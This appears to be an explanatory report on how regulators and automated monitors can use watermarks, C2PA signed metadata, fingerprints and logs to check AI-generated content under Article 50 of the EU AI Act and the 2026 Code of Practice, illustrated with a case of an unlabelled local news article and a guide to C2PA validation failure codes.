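# What regulators and automated monitors can verify from machine-readable marks in AI outputs

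## What a machine-readable mark is and what happens when someone queries it

A machine-readable mark is a sign that software can find in, or attached to, an image, recording, video or passage of text produced by an AI system. The company that supplies the system, its provider, adds the mark so that others can later check whether a file came from that system. European Union law now requires providers to mark their systems' outputs, and in June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), no single method is reliable enough under the Code, so in most cases a provider that signs up must use at least a watermark and, where the file format supports it, signed metadata. Fingerprinting or logging may be used as well.

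Readers, journalists and online platforms query these marks. Platforms often do so through automated monitors that run without a person watching. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether AI systems meet EU law, may also query them. There is usually a deployer between the provider and the reader, which is an organisation or person, such as a publisher, that uses the AI system professionally.

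### Metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and logs

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, separate from the picture or sound itself. The main format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls such a record a manifest. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that the Code names no technology for signed metadata but that only C2PA's format meets the Code's criteria. A manifest can state which tool made the file and what edits followed, and a digital signature shows who signed the record and whether anyone altered it afterwards. The standard is public, so anyone can read a manifest without asking the provider. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, explain that the cryptographic link holds only as long as the file's bytes stay the same. Re-encoding,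 resizing, taking a screenshot or uploading to a platform will strip or invalidate the manifest, even if nobody intends to deceive. Free-form text has nowhere to keep a manifest, so a paragraph copied from a chat window carries none.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, through small adjustments to pixels or audio samples or, in text, through the choice of words. OpenAI describes its text watermark as a pattern in the wording across a passage, without hidden characters or unusual punctuation. A detector (software or an online service that reports whether a given provider's mark is present) usually needs a secret key to find the signal, so in practice the provider decides who can read it. A watermark can survive a screenshot that would destroy metadata, but it holds less information than metadata does. Paraphrasing damages text watermarks, while compression and cropping damage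 some image watermarks and leave others readable. Some outputs have no room for a signal. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, which has only one correct answer and so leaves the system no choice of words in which to hide anything. The Code exempts text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

A fingerprint does not change the content. The provider computes a compact description of the output and stores it in a registry, and anyone with access to the registry can compute the same kind of description for a copy and look for a near match. This works even for an archive that nobody marked when it was created. It fails if the item never entered the registry, or if edits have moved the copy's description too far from the original's. The risk of matching the wrong item also grows with the size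 of the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service holding millions of items needs a false-match rate of at most one in ten million per comparison. Even at that rate, a search through a million items has nearly a one in ten chance of returning at least one false match, if the errors are independent. Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprint matching. In their tests, adding a watermark pushed one openly standardised fingerprint past its matching threshold for 62% of images, so a provider that fingerprints an image before watermarking it could fail to recognise its own image.

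Logging means that the provider records each generation on its own servers. Editing a file cannot damage the log, but a heavily edited file may be hard to trace to its entry. Evidence may be missing if the provider deletes entries, keeps them only briefly or records generations inconsistently, and outsiders see only what the provider shows them or what an authority can make it hand over. Because a log may also reveal what people asked for, the Code requires logging to protect privacy, but Wilson Sonsini observes that the Code does not explain in detail how.

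### The word "watermarking"

Policy documents use "watermarking" for most of these things. Fábrega and colleagues collected 49 documents from the United States and the EU, published from January 2022 to January 2025, and coded how each described the technology. Of these, 43 were bills or enacted laws. Some documents used the word only for a hidden signal, while others included metadata, visible stamps, or any means of tracking where content came from. Five bills used the term without defining it. A Vermont bill defined it as embedded information, reasonably difficult to remove, that lets a consumer check whether content is synthetic. A Pennsylvania bill called for a mark that covers 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity, which only a visible stamp could satisfy. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described watermarking as a way to show that content verifiably comes from you, which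 is closer to proving content authentic than to flagging it as artificial.

The confusion matters in practice because software that reads metadata will miss a signal in the pixels. Only two of the fourteen bills that required some imperceptible disclosure mentioned a detection process. Read literally, the other twelve would accept a watermark that nobody can detect. Only seven of the 43 documents became law, so the counts are better evidence of how legislators talk than of what the law requires of providers today.

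In this report, a *mark* is anything machine-readable in or attached to an output, whether metadata or watermark. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself, and a *label* is a caption or stamp meant for people to see. Fingerprints and log entries are not marks, because they leave the output unchanged, but a query may use them too.

### Detectors of marks and classifiers of style

A mark detector looks for something that the provider put there on purpose. Other products also sold as "AI detectors" guess whether an AI system made a text or image from the text's style or the image's flaws. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes the first approach as cooperation and the second as a contest. Developers train generative systems to produce content that is statistically hard to tell from human work, so better training leaves fewer imperfections for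 a style classifier to detect. A watermark provider instead adds a pattern that makes detection easier. Because the pattern is deliberate, its designers can often calculate the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly reports as marked. Such guarantees are hard to give for a classifier, since people may happen to write in the style it associates with AI. OpenAI once offered a classifier and later withdrew it.

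Even a classifier that never erred could not establish an image's provenance, or where it came from. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark Google puts on all its AI-generated images, notes that knowing an image is AI-generated does not identify the system that produced it. The classifier's advantage is that it can return an estimate for any file, whereas a mark detector misses output from providers outside its scheme and from models that people run on their own machines without a watermark.

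Neither tool shows how the work was divided between the person and the system. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) treats the author's declaration of what AI did as separate from both detection and metadata checking.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a platform's monitor receives an image. It first reads the metadata. If there is a manifest, the monitor checks the signature, computes a checksum (a short value derived from the content), and compares it with the one stored in the manifest. If there is no manifest, its absence provides little information, because many ordinary steps remove manifests.

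Next the monitor looks for a watermark, and it has to choose which provider's detector to query. According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system in turn. The Code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to offer a better method, for instance a common standard for routing queries or a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector. Some providers already share technology. OpenAI's verification page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and checks for both a C2PA manifest associated with OpenAI and SynthID, Google's watermark, which OpenAI also uses. Every such query sends the file to a company, so the Code requires detection services not to keep a copy.

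The detector turns what it finds into a score. In a well-designed scheme, the score reflects how likely it is that content without the watermark would show a signal this strong, and the service compares it with a threshold its operator has chosen. The user may see only the verdict. In this arrangement, the provider uses its own tool to check for its own marks, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) objects that EU law does not require any detection interface outside the vendors' control. Fábrega and colleagues ask how anyone would notice if a detector's operator gave false answers.

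The monitor then has to label the image, block it, pass it to a person, or do nothing. OpenAI tells users that a detected signal indicates content "generated by, or exported from" its tools, which leaves open how much of the image a person made. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta's users complained when authentic photographs they had only retouched with AI tools got the same label as wholly synthetic ones, and Meta changed its policy. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises turning a hidden provenance signal into a visible "AI-generated" label on work that a person and a system made together.

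A detector may find nothing for several reasons. A person may have made the image, or it may come from a model that adds no mark or from a provider whose detector the monitor did not call. An edit may also have removed the mark.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints under realistic attacks to work out which results deserve confidence. The Decoder reports that 20 combinations allowed high-confidence authentication. Each needed either a valid manifest whose checksums matched the content, or a watermark that pointed to such a manifest in outside storage. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only these results and leave weaker signals, such as a possible fingerprint match, to forensic specialists, so a monitor that follows this advice will report nothing for the other 40 combinations.

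### Presence, integrity, origin, conduct

People draw conclusions of very different strength from a result such as "watermark found", and it helps to keep four of them apart.

The weakest is *presence*: a mark is there. To support it a monitor needs a detector's result and a known false-positive rate.

*Integrity* is the claim that nobody has altered the content since it was marked. The presence of a mark does not establish this, and the presence of a watermark is hardly evidence for it, because engineers design watermarks to survive alteration. A doctored picture can still carry a readable watermark. Susser and colleagues call the AI watermark functionally opposite to a digital signature, which ought to break when someone changes the document. To support integrity, the monitor needs a signature that it can check against the current content.

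*Origin* is the claim that the mark identifies a source. An intact mark may still be somebody else's work. In most current schemes the same key serves to write the watermark and to read it, so whoever holds the key can mark new content in the provider's name. An attacker without the key may also manage it, given enough marked samples to learn from. Fábrega and colleagues point to the reverse trick as well: for a fixed image, a company can often construct a key that makes the image seem to bear its watermark, and so claim a picture it never generated. Evidence of origin therefore has to include who controlled the key and how hard the mark is to forge. (The order of the claims is not perfectly strict. A robust watermark may point to the right source after an edit has ruined integrity. But anyone who wants to hold that source responsible for the content as it now looks needs both.)

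*Conduct* is the claim that someone obeyed or broke a rule, and the file alone can seldom establish it. A provider's duty to mark covers its outputs in general, so one marked image does not show that the provider complied. An unmarked image does not show a breach either if a platform could have stripped the mark after the image was generated. Where the rule binds the publisher, the relevant facts are who read the text before publication and what they knew about its source. A monitor would need records and testimony to establish those facts, and would also have to interpret the rule.

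### An unlabelled article about a local vote

Take a case that involves all four. A local news site publishes an article about an upcoming vote in its town. Someone at the site wrote it with an AI system, and above it stands an AI-generated picture of people queuing outside a town hall. Neither the text nor the picture has a label. EU law requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with exceptions, one of them for text that a person has reviewed. A monitor flags the page, and a regulator, who sees only what any reader sees, opens a file. The regulator would want to know:

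- Which AI systems produced the text and the picture, and do their providers mark outputs of that kind?
- Did each output carry a mark when it left the system, and what happened to it when an editor pasted the text and the site's software resized the picture?
- Which detectors can the regulator query, and will any of them take a passage of pasted text?
- If a detector finds a mark, how often does it err on articles of this length, and could someone have forged the mark?
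- If it finds nothing, did a provider fail to mark, did a mark get lost, or did the monitor suspect the wrong page?
- How much of the article did the system write, and did anyone at the site review it and take responsibility before publication?
- Does the picture show a real town hall, so that residents would take it for a photograph?
- Did the site, or either of the providers, break a rule?

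## What the law requires providers to mark, expose and hand over

In the case of the unlabelled article about a town's vote, the regulator's claims on the companies behind the text and the picture rest on Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially ...". Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed is exempt only if someone also takes editorial responsibility for it. Under Article 50(5), people must get this information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. The AI companies are therefore responsible for missing marks, and the news site is responsible for missing labels. The site would have to label the picture even if it contained a hidden watermark.

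In the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of 10 June 2026, six independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) turned these paragraphs into commitments that a company can sign, with one section for providers and another for deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret the whole of Article 50. The Commission notes in the full text, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), that its reading is not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

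The Commission reads the second paragraph as requiring providers both to mark their outputs and to make a means of detection available. Together, the marks and detectors must be reliable, robust, interoperable and effective. They are reliable if the detector can tell the provider's unaltered outputs from other content, and robust if it can still do so after ordinary edits or a deliberate attack. They are interoperable if they work across different companies' systems, and effective if people can make use of the result.

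All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. Cost is also a factor, but the Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot cite a lack of engineers as a reason not to comply. Providers do not have to adopt techniques that are still experimental.

The Commission also decided that, for an invisible mark, "first exposure" occurs when someone opens the detector to verify a piece of content. A reader who doesn't check will therefore learn nothing from the provider's mark, and has to depend on the deployer's label or on a platform that runs the check and shows the result.

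One of the regulator's questions was whether the picture shows a real town hall. Lawyers have described the deepfake rule differently on whether the subject must be real. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the rule covers only content that resembles a real, identifiable person, object, place or event. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the final Guidelines, reports a broader test that includes things that could plausibly exist, such as a photorealistic portrait of an invented person. Under the broader test, inventing the town hall would not exempt the site if residents could mistake the picture for a photograph.

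### Which systems, and from when

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to start marking outputs. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The extension covered only marking and detection, so chatbot providers still had to make sure from August that people knew they were talking to a machine. Providers do not have to go back and mark outputs generated before 2 August.

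This makes an unmarked image harder to interpret. If an image was made in October 2026, the provider had a duty to mark it if the system launched in September 2026, but not yet if the system launched in 2025. A monitor therefore has to establish both which system made the image and when, normally from the metadata. Without metadata, it may have to ask the provider for any logs or work from the date the image first appeared online, which shows only that the image was made no later than that.

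The site's own duty to label follows different date rules. For the picture, the relevant date is when the system generated it, but for the article it is when the site published it. A draft from July therefore needs a label if the site published it in September and no exception applies.

Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said as the transition ended that providers must now mark outputs and that authorities can fine them. It predicted that students who hand in chatbot essays would notice the change most. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) advised businesses to work out where they use AI to generate content, whether they count as provider or deployer in each case, and whether they have suitable marks and labels.

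Some companies had moved earlier. Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. Google, one of the signatories, was developing marking and detection with SynthID and Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA's signed metadata. It also warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse people. TikTok claimed to have tagged more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, detection systems and marks. None of these figures measures how many AI outputs carried a readable mark after 2 December, which only an audit can establish.

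The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, although the Commission would not apply it merely because a file reached Europe in a way the provider could not foresee. According to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*, China, South Korea, India and some US states have begun developing or enforcing their own rules. A provider that sells worldwide may therefore need the same file to comply with several sets of rules.

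### Outputs that need no mark

Article 50(2) covers audio, images, video and text. The European Commission's Guidelines exclude much of this, and a monitor that ignores the exclusions will report breaches where there are none.

The marking duty does not cover source code. The Commission defines source code as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that is meant for a computer to interpret or run, including ordinary-language comments that form part of the code. Configuration files and schemas are also excluded. The law firm William Fry doubts that the exclusion is absolute. It argues that separate documentation or explanatory text from the same system would still count as ordinary text, though it acknowledges that the exact boundary is uncertain. If the firm is right, a coding assistant's answer could contain a script that needs no mark and an explanation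 that does.

Machine-to-machine output is also excluded, as long as software processes it automatically and no person perceives it. The rule exists to stop people from being deceived, and the Commission sees no such risk in this case. Its examples are anti-spam signals and communication between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web). An agent's provider has to mark what the agent writes or draws for people, but not the agent's intermediate reasoning or its requests to websites.

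This exclusion leaves a large gap for automated monitoring. Someone who watches the traffic between agents cannot expect marks in it, so their absence is not a reason for suspicion. But if an operator puts an exchange between two agents into a report for customers, the exclusion probably no longer applies to that text.

Very short outputs such as single words, image captions and button labels are excluded too. A provider also need not mark the result when its system only performs standard editing or does not substantially change the input. The Commission includes grammar correction, noise reduction, the colouring of black-and-white pictures and translation in this exception. The duty does cover partly artificial content, including summaries, rewrites that change style, structure and meaning, and pictures in which the system has replaced a person's face.

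In the town-vote case, the article could lawfully lack a watermark for several reasons. The writer may have drafted it by hand and had a system correct the grammar, or may have had the system translate a report from a neighbouring country. The regulator needs to know what the writer asked the system to do to distinguish these cases from a breach by the provider.

The marking rules are lighter in a few closed settings. Metadata alone is enough for something like a car's navigation system, if technical measures keep the output inside the product. Strictly technical documents need no mark if only a limited group of professionals will see them and safeguards keep them inside the organisations concerned. Live content in a game or virtual-reality session may also be exempt if marking is not feasible, nobody records the content, and the people exposed to it know it is artificial.

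### What goes into the file

The Code uses "will" for measures signatories must meet and "encouraged" or "may" for the rest, so its wording shows fairly precisely which measures a regulator can count on finding.

The Code requires providers to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark. The same rule covers text inside a structured file, such as a PDF, a Word document or a web page. Free-form text has only the watermark, which providers must apply above 200 tokens even though the signal may be weak. A passage just over that limit may be too short for a detector to identify the watermark with confidence.

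If the site's writer had the AI system export its draft as a Word document, the document should carry both metadata and a watermark. Once the writer pastes the paragraphs into the site's publishing software, the metadata stays in the document, and the regulator can look only for whatever remains of the watermark after the writer's edits.

The compulsory metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and include a digital signature and, if the time is available to the system, a timestamp. The Code encourages providers to add the names of the AI system and the company, and the type of operation, such as removing an object. Providers may also include the model's identifier and version number. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell from a compliant record which model produced the content.

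The signature helps by pointing to whoever controls the signing key. But providers may rely on marks added by the maker of the underlying model or a specialist firm, so the signer may not be the company with the legal duty. The Code also sets looser key-security requirements for systems that run on a user's own device and cannot keep a key safe there.

The Commission stresses that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to fulfil it. Under the Code, providers may include personal details if the user asks, preferably in a separate part of the metadata. Without such a request, a mark on the town-hall picture could lead the regulator to an AI company, but not to the employee who typed the prompt. Providers also have no duty to record a file's full history, so the mark may contain nothing about later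 edits.

Under the Code, a signatory must make best efforts to preserve existing metadata when a user feeds a marked image into its system. The signatory's terms or documentation must forbid users to strip metadata on purpose, with exceptions such as security audits and research, and the signatory must not supply or promote tools designed to circumvent marks. For open-source systems, describing this as best practice in the documentation is enough.

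Platforms are a weak point. A platform that only hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer of the system that made it, and the Commission can only encourage it to preserve the marks. An upload can strip a manifest, yet the AI Act puts no duty to preserve marks on the company that handles the file at that step. (Very large platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and the Commission suggests that marks can help them do so.)

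Logs and fingerprints are optional, and a provider cannot rely on them alone. A signatory that keeps them must confine them to outputs, give users control over what it records and for how long, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. The Code expressly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. This sensibly protects journalists and other users, but it makes enforcement harder. The prompt would often be the best evidence of whether the site's writer asked for a translation or a whole article, and the regulator cannot assume that anyone has kept it.

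### Detectors and who may use them

A signatory has to supply a way to detect the mark for every marking technique it uses. It can release detection software, run an online detection service, or publish a specification that lets anyone build a detector. This choice determines how much a regulator has to trust the company it is investigating. An authority can check signed metadata on its own computer. Watermarks have no common standard yet, and if a provider offers only an online service, the authority has to upload the file and rely on the provider's result.

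*Watermarks Without Verification* objects that vendors control the watermark detectors, which the Guidelines partly address. Under the Guidelines, providers must rely on public, industry-standard detectors that any third party can implement, ideally on the user's own device, and may use their own tools only until such standards exist. The objection still applies because the Commission set no date for those standards and the Guidelines are not binding.

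Detection must be free, except that a signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if its detector is expensive to run. It can never charge for or cap queries from market surveillance authorities, other regulators, the police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, or civil society organisations. Unlimited access matters because an authority has to run a great many files through a detector to estimate its error rate.

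The general public should normally have access to the detector if they may come across the content. Text is the main exception. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that detectors for free-form text are less reliable and may mislead people, so signatories may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need. Authorities, journalists and educational organisations can qualify, but a resident who reads the article about the vote may not. The greater risk that Infostart foresees for students could arise only after a teacher had passed the provider's access controls. The restriction is supposed to end when better text detectors become the state of the art.

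Where feasible, a detection result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or another technique. Other techniques include forensic detection, the Code's term for classifiers that work without a mark. The drafters did not consider these classifiers mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so they made them optional and let providers restrict the results to experts.

Anyone who submits a file can also ask for a signed copy of the result. The copy must contain at least a hash, or checksum, of the file, an address or other identifier for the detector, and a timestamp. A regulator can use it months later to show what result the detector returned for that file, and the provider cannot easily deny it.

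Since the provider may not keep the submitted file, the regulator must keep its own byte-for-byte copy. If someone opens the picture and saves it again, the hash will no longer match. The signed result need not include the detector's version, or the score and threshold behind the verdict. If the provider updates its detector and the answer changes, the regulator can still use the signed result to prove what the service reported on the day, but not to explain why.

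To make the right watermark detector easier to find by 2 February 2027, signatories may use a common routing method, a public signpost, a shared detector that any other signatory can join, or another arrangement that works comparably well. The option they choose must not damage the other watermarks in the file. In the meantime, they must publish instructions for reaching their detectors. Because signatories can choose different options, a monitor may still have to support several of them after the deadline.

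A signatory may retire a detector if it offers a replacement that performs at least as well and can still read the old marks. If it stops offering a detector it built itself and provides no replacement, it must make that detector available to the market surveillance authorities. The public then loses access, but the authorities can still check old content. They will need to guard what they receive, because a key that can be used to detect a watermark can usually also be used to add it, and a leak could let others forge the company's mark. The handover clause covers only detectors that the signatory developed itself, so it does not settle what happens when a specialist supplier of detectors goes out of business.

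### What an authority can demand, and who enforces

A detector checks one file at a time. To assess the general practice of a provider that has signed the Code, a market surveillance authority can make a reasoned request for the provider's documents describing how it has carried out the Code's measures, and for access to its marking and detection solutions.

Access to the marking side may prove the more valuable of the two because it would let an authority run a known-origin test, in which the authority generates the outputs itself and so knows which should carry a mark. It could then crop, compress or paraphrase them and count how many the detector still finds. The documents, by contrast, only have to describe the compliance process at a high level, and smaller companies can keep theirs simpler. Authorities have to protect any trade secrets they obtain.

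Signatories also have to test their own systems under realistic conditions, before launch and regularly afterwards. They measure error rates on marked outputs and on other content, across different lengths, sizes and subjects. They repeat the measurements after ordinary processing. For images, this includes taking screenshots, cropping, and printing and then scanning. For text, it includes paraphrasing and translating into another language and back. They also have to test their systems against attacks, such as copying a mark onto other content. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use internal ones, and they do not have to bring in independent experts.

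For a provider that has signed the Code, the position is as follows.

| What can be queried | What it contains | Who can query it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata in images, audio, video and structured text files | Required: whether AI generated or manipulated the content, a signature, and the time where known. Optional: system, company, model and version, type of edit | Anyone with a tool that reads the public standard | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
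| Watermark in images, audio and video | A detectable signal; no required data fields | Anyone who may be exposed to the content | Same dates; interoperable access by 2 February 2027 |
| Watermark in free-form text above 200 tokens | A detectable signal; no required data fields | Verified experts, including authorities, if the provider restricts access | Same dates; interoperable access by 2 February 2027 |
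| Signed detection result | The file's hash, the detector's identifier and a timestamp, at least | Whoever submits the file | As soon as the detector is available |
| Compliance documents, and access to marking and detection solutions | How the provider carried out the Code's measures | Market surveillance authorities, on reasoned request | Once the duty applies to the system |
| The provider's own detector, after it shuts down without a replacement | The means of reading old marks | Market surveillance authorities | When the provider stops offering it |
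| Fingerprints and logs | Optional; outputs only | Depends on the provider's arrangements | No fixed date |

The member states' market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is responsible where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

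The town-vote case could easily involve more than one enforcer. If the article came from a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the marking of the text. If the picture came from a small company's app running on somebody else's model, a national authority would supervise the marking of the picture. A national authority would also deal with the site's failure to label either of them. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, so a resident who distrusts the picture does not have to wait for a monitor to flag it.

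The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. When setting a fine, an authority must consider factors that no detector can determine, such as whether the breach was deliberate, how long it lasted and how far the company cooperated.

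### Why following the Code does not settle the matter

On 8 July 2026 the Commission issued an Opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 50. According to Reed Smith, the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion a day later. Providers and deployers may now rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission's Opinion, as quoted by Mondaq, adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code already contained the same reservation.

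These two statements are consistent because the Opinion covers only the measures as written. The Commission did not examine whether a particular company has carried them out or whether its marks can be found in its outputs. A signature is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a senior executive has promised to follow the measures. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company that signs a section must accept all the commitments in it, but can withdraw its signature later. Some signatories may not even be subject to the duty to mark, since makers of AI models and suppliers of watermarking tools can also sign.

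The Code calls for "low error rates" and a "high level of reliability" without giving a number for either. Two providers could both test their image watermarks after cropping, document the tests honestly and hand over the results, yet one detector might miss 1% of the marked images and the other 30%. Because the Code sets no threshold, an authority deciding whether the second provider has failed has to go back to Article 50 and ask what was technically feasible for that kind of content at the time.

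What is feasible will also change. Providers have to adapt their marks and detectors continuously as the state of the art develops, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers about the Code, describes plans to review the Code at least every two years. A company could therefore follow every measure in the current version and still fall behind what the Act requires. If a case reached the Court of Justice, the Court would interpret the Act itself and would not have to accept the Commission's view of the Code.

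A failure to follow the Code does not prove a breach of the Act either, because companies do not have to sign the Code and non-signatories may comply by other adequate means. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects the Code to be the main reference point for authorities, with closer scrutiny for companies outside it. The Guidelines support her view. Non-signatories should explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and system access. For signatories, the authorities will concentrate on whether they have kept their commitments. If an authority does find a breach, it may reduce the fine in light of the commitments the company has carried out.

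## What a valid signature on metadata proves

Signed metadata is the only mark that a regulator can check without help from the company that wrote it. Suppose the news site hands over the picture of the queue outside the town hall as the image app exported it, before the site's software resized it. The app came out in September 2026 and its maker has signed the Code, so the file should contain a manifest.

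C2PA publishes the rules for writing and reading manifests. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Each assertion is a statement about the file, for instance which tool made it. The claim lists the assertions together with a hash, or checksum, of each one. The claim signature is a digital signature on that list. Much simplified, the manifest for the picture could look like this:

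```
claim generator:        ExampleImageApp 4.1
assertions:
  c2pa.actions.v2
    action:             c2pa.created
    digitalSourceType:  ...trainedAlgorithmicMedia
    softwareAgent:      ExampleImageModel
  c2pa.hash.data
    alg:                sha256
    hash:               9f2c41...e7
claim signature:
    certificate:        Example Imaging Ltd, issued by Example Trust CA
    value:              5b10d8...3a
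    timestamp:          2026-09-21 09:12 UTC
```

The `digitalSourceType` field declares AI generation, and its value here means that a trained model created the media. The `c2pa.hash.data` entry ties the manifest to this picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires exactly one in an ordinary manifest. Because the manifest sits inside the file, the app has to exclude the manifest's bytes when it computes the hash, and it may exclude others.

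The certificate links the signing key to a named holder. An issuing authority vouches for the link, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The holder is usually the company behind the tool, not the news site that published the picture. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes an optional addition that lets a named person or organisation sign chosen statements separately from the tool. The news site could use it to sign statements about the picture in its own name.

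When someone edits a file in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new manifest and lists the earlier version of the file as an ingredient. Validators (the programs that check manifests) compare the content only with the newest manifest, called the active manifest.

Even the article could now have a manifest, since C2PA lists plain text documents among the formats added in version 2.3, although the Code still expects only a watermark in free-form text. The manifest's hash would cover the wording, so if an editor moved one comma, the text would no longer match it.

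### How a validator reaches its verdict

To check a manifest, the validator first looks for it inside the file and then, if it isn't there, in places such as a web address in the file's ordinary metadata. If an image contains two separate sets of manifests, the validator must treat both as invalid and proceed as though there were none, so a result of "no manifest" can also mean that the image contains two sets.

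Once it has the claim, the validator checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on its trust list. It also looks for any sign that the issuer has revoked the certificate, and for a trusted timestamp, which is a separate authority's signed statement that the signature existed at a given moment. It recomputes the hash of every assertion, checks the ingredients in the same way, and recomputes the hash of the content. Each check produces a code. C2PA defines dozens of failure codes, and the ones below cover the situations a monitor is most likely to encounter.

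| Failure code | What the validator found | What a monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `manifest.inaccessible` | The manifest should be at an outside address, but the validator could not fetch it | Nothing about the picture; try again later |
| `claim.missing`, `claim.malformed` | The record lacks a readable claim | Damage or faulty software; there are no statements to rely on |
| `claim.hardBindings.missing` | No hash connects the record to any content | The statements could be about a different file |
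| `claimSignature.mismatch` | The signature does not fit the claim | The claim has changed since signing, so nobody can attribute it to the signer |
| `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch`, `assertion.missing` | A statement differs from the one in the signed list, or has gone | Somebody or something changed the record |
| `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | The content does not fit the hash | The content changed after signing, or this is the wrong manifest; the code does not separate the two |
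| `signingCredential.untrusted` | The issuer is on none of the validator's trust lists | The name in the certificate is unproven; a validator with other lists may accept it |
| `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | The issuer has revoked the certificate | Do not rely on the signature; someone may have misused the key |
| `claimSignature.outsideValidity` | The signature falls outside the certificate's dates, or the certificate has expired and there is no usable timestamp | The file may simply be old |
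| `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` | The record of an earlier version has changed | The history before the latest step is unreliable |

C2PA grades manifests at three levels. A *well-formed* manifest follows the format. It is also *valid* if the signature matches the signed data, the dates are acceptable and the validator has found no revocation. A valid manifest is *trusted* if its certificate can be traced to an accepted authority. Anyone can produce a valid manifest with a certificate they issued to themselves, so a monitor that needs to identify the signer should accept only trusted manifests.

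Validation software often reports only a summary of its findings. One open-source library that a monitor could build on reduces the result to Invalid, Valid or Trusted, and according to docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, it may also return Invalid because someone has switched validation off. A monitor should therefore store the individual status codes, including those that C2PA classes as informational. An informational code never makes a manifest invalid, but it can show that the validator skipped the revocation check, ignored a faulty timestamp or found parts of the file that the hash doesn't cover.

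### What follows from a valid result

Suppose the town-hall picture passes every check with the top grade. The signature protects the claim, the claim contains the hash of each assertion, and one of those assertions contains the hash of the picture. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim, and if they correct the claim, the signature fails. To pass the checks, they would need the signing key or a second picture with the same hash, and nobody knows how to make such a picture for an algorithm like SHA-256.

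The regulator can therefore conclude that whoever held the key certified as Example Imaging's signed these statements about this file, and that the bytes covered by the hash have not changed since. This establishes presence, integrity and the origin of the record, but not the origin of the picture. One of the signed statements is that the company's model generated the picture, and the signature shows only that the company made that statement.

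A valid signature protects only the bytes under the hash, which may not include all of the metadata. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location outside the hash so that people can remove it later for privacy. A validator that C2PA had certified as conforming did not detect the change and displayed the false location. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification gives validators an informational code for extra exclusions of this kind, so a monitor that reads the codes can at least detect that part of the file is unprotected.

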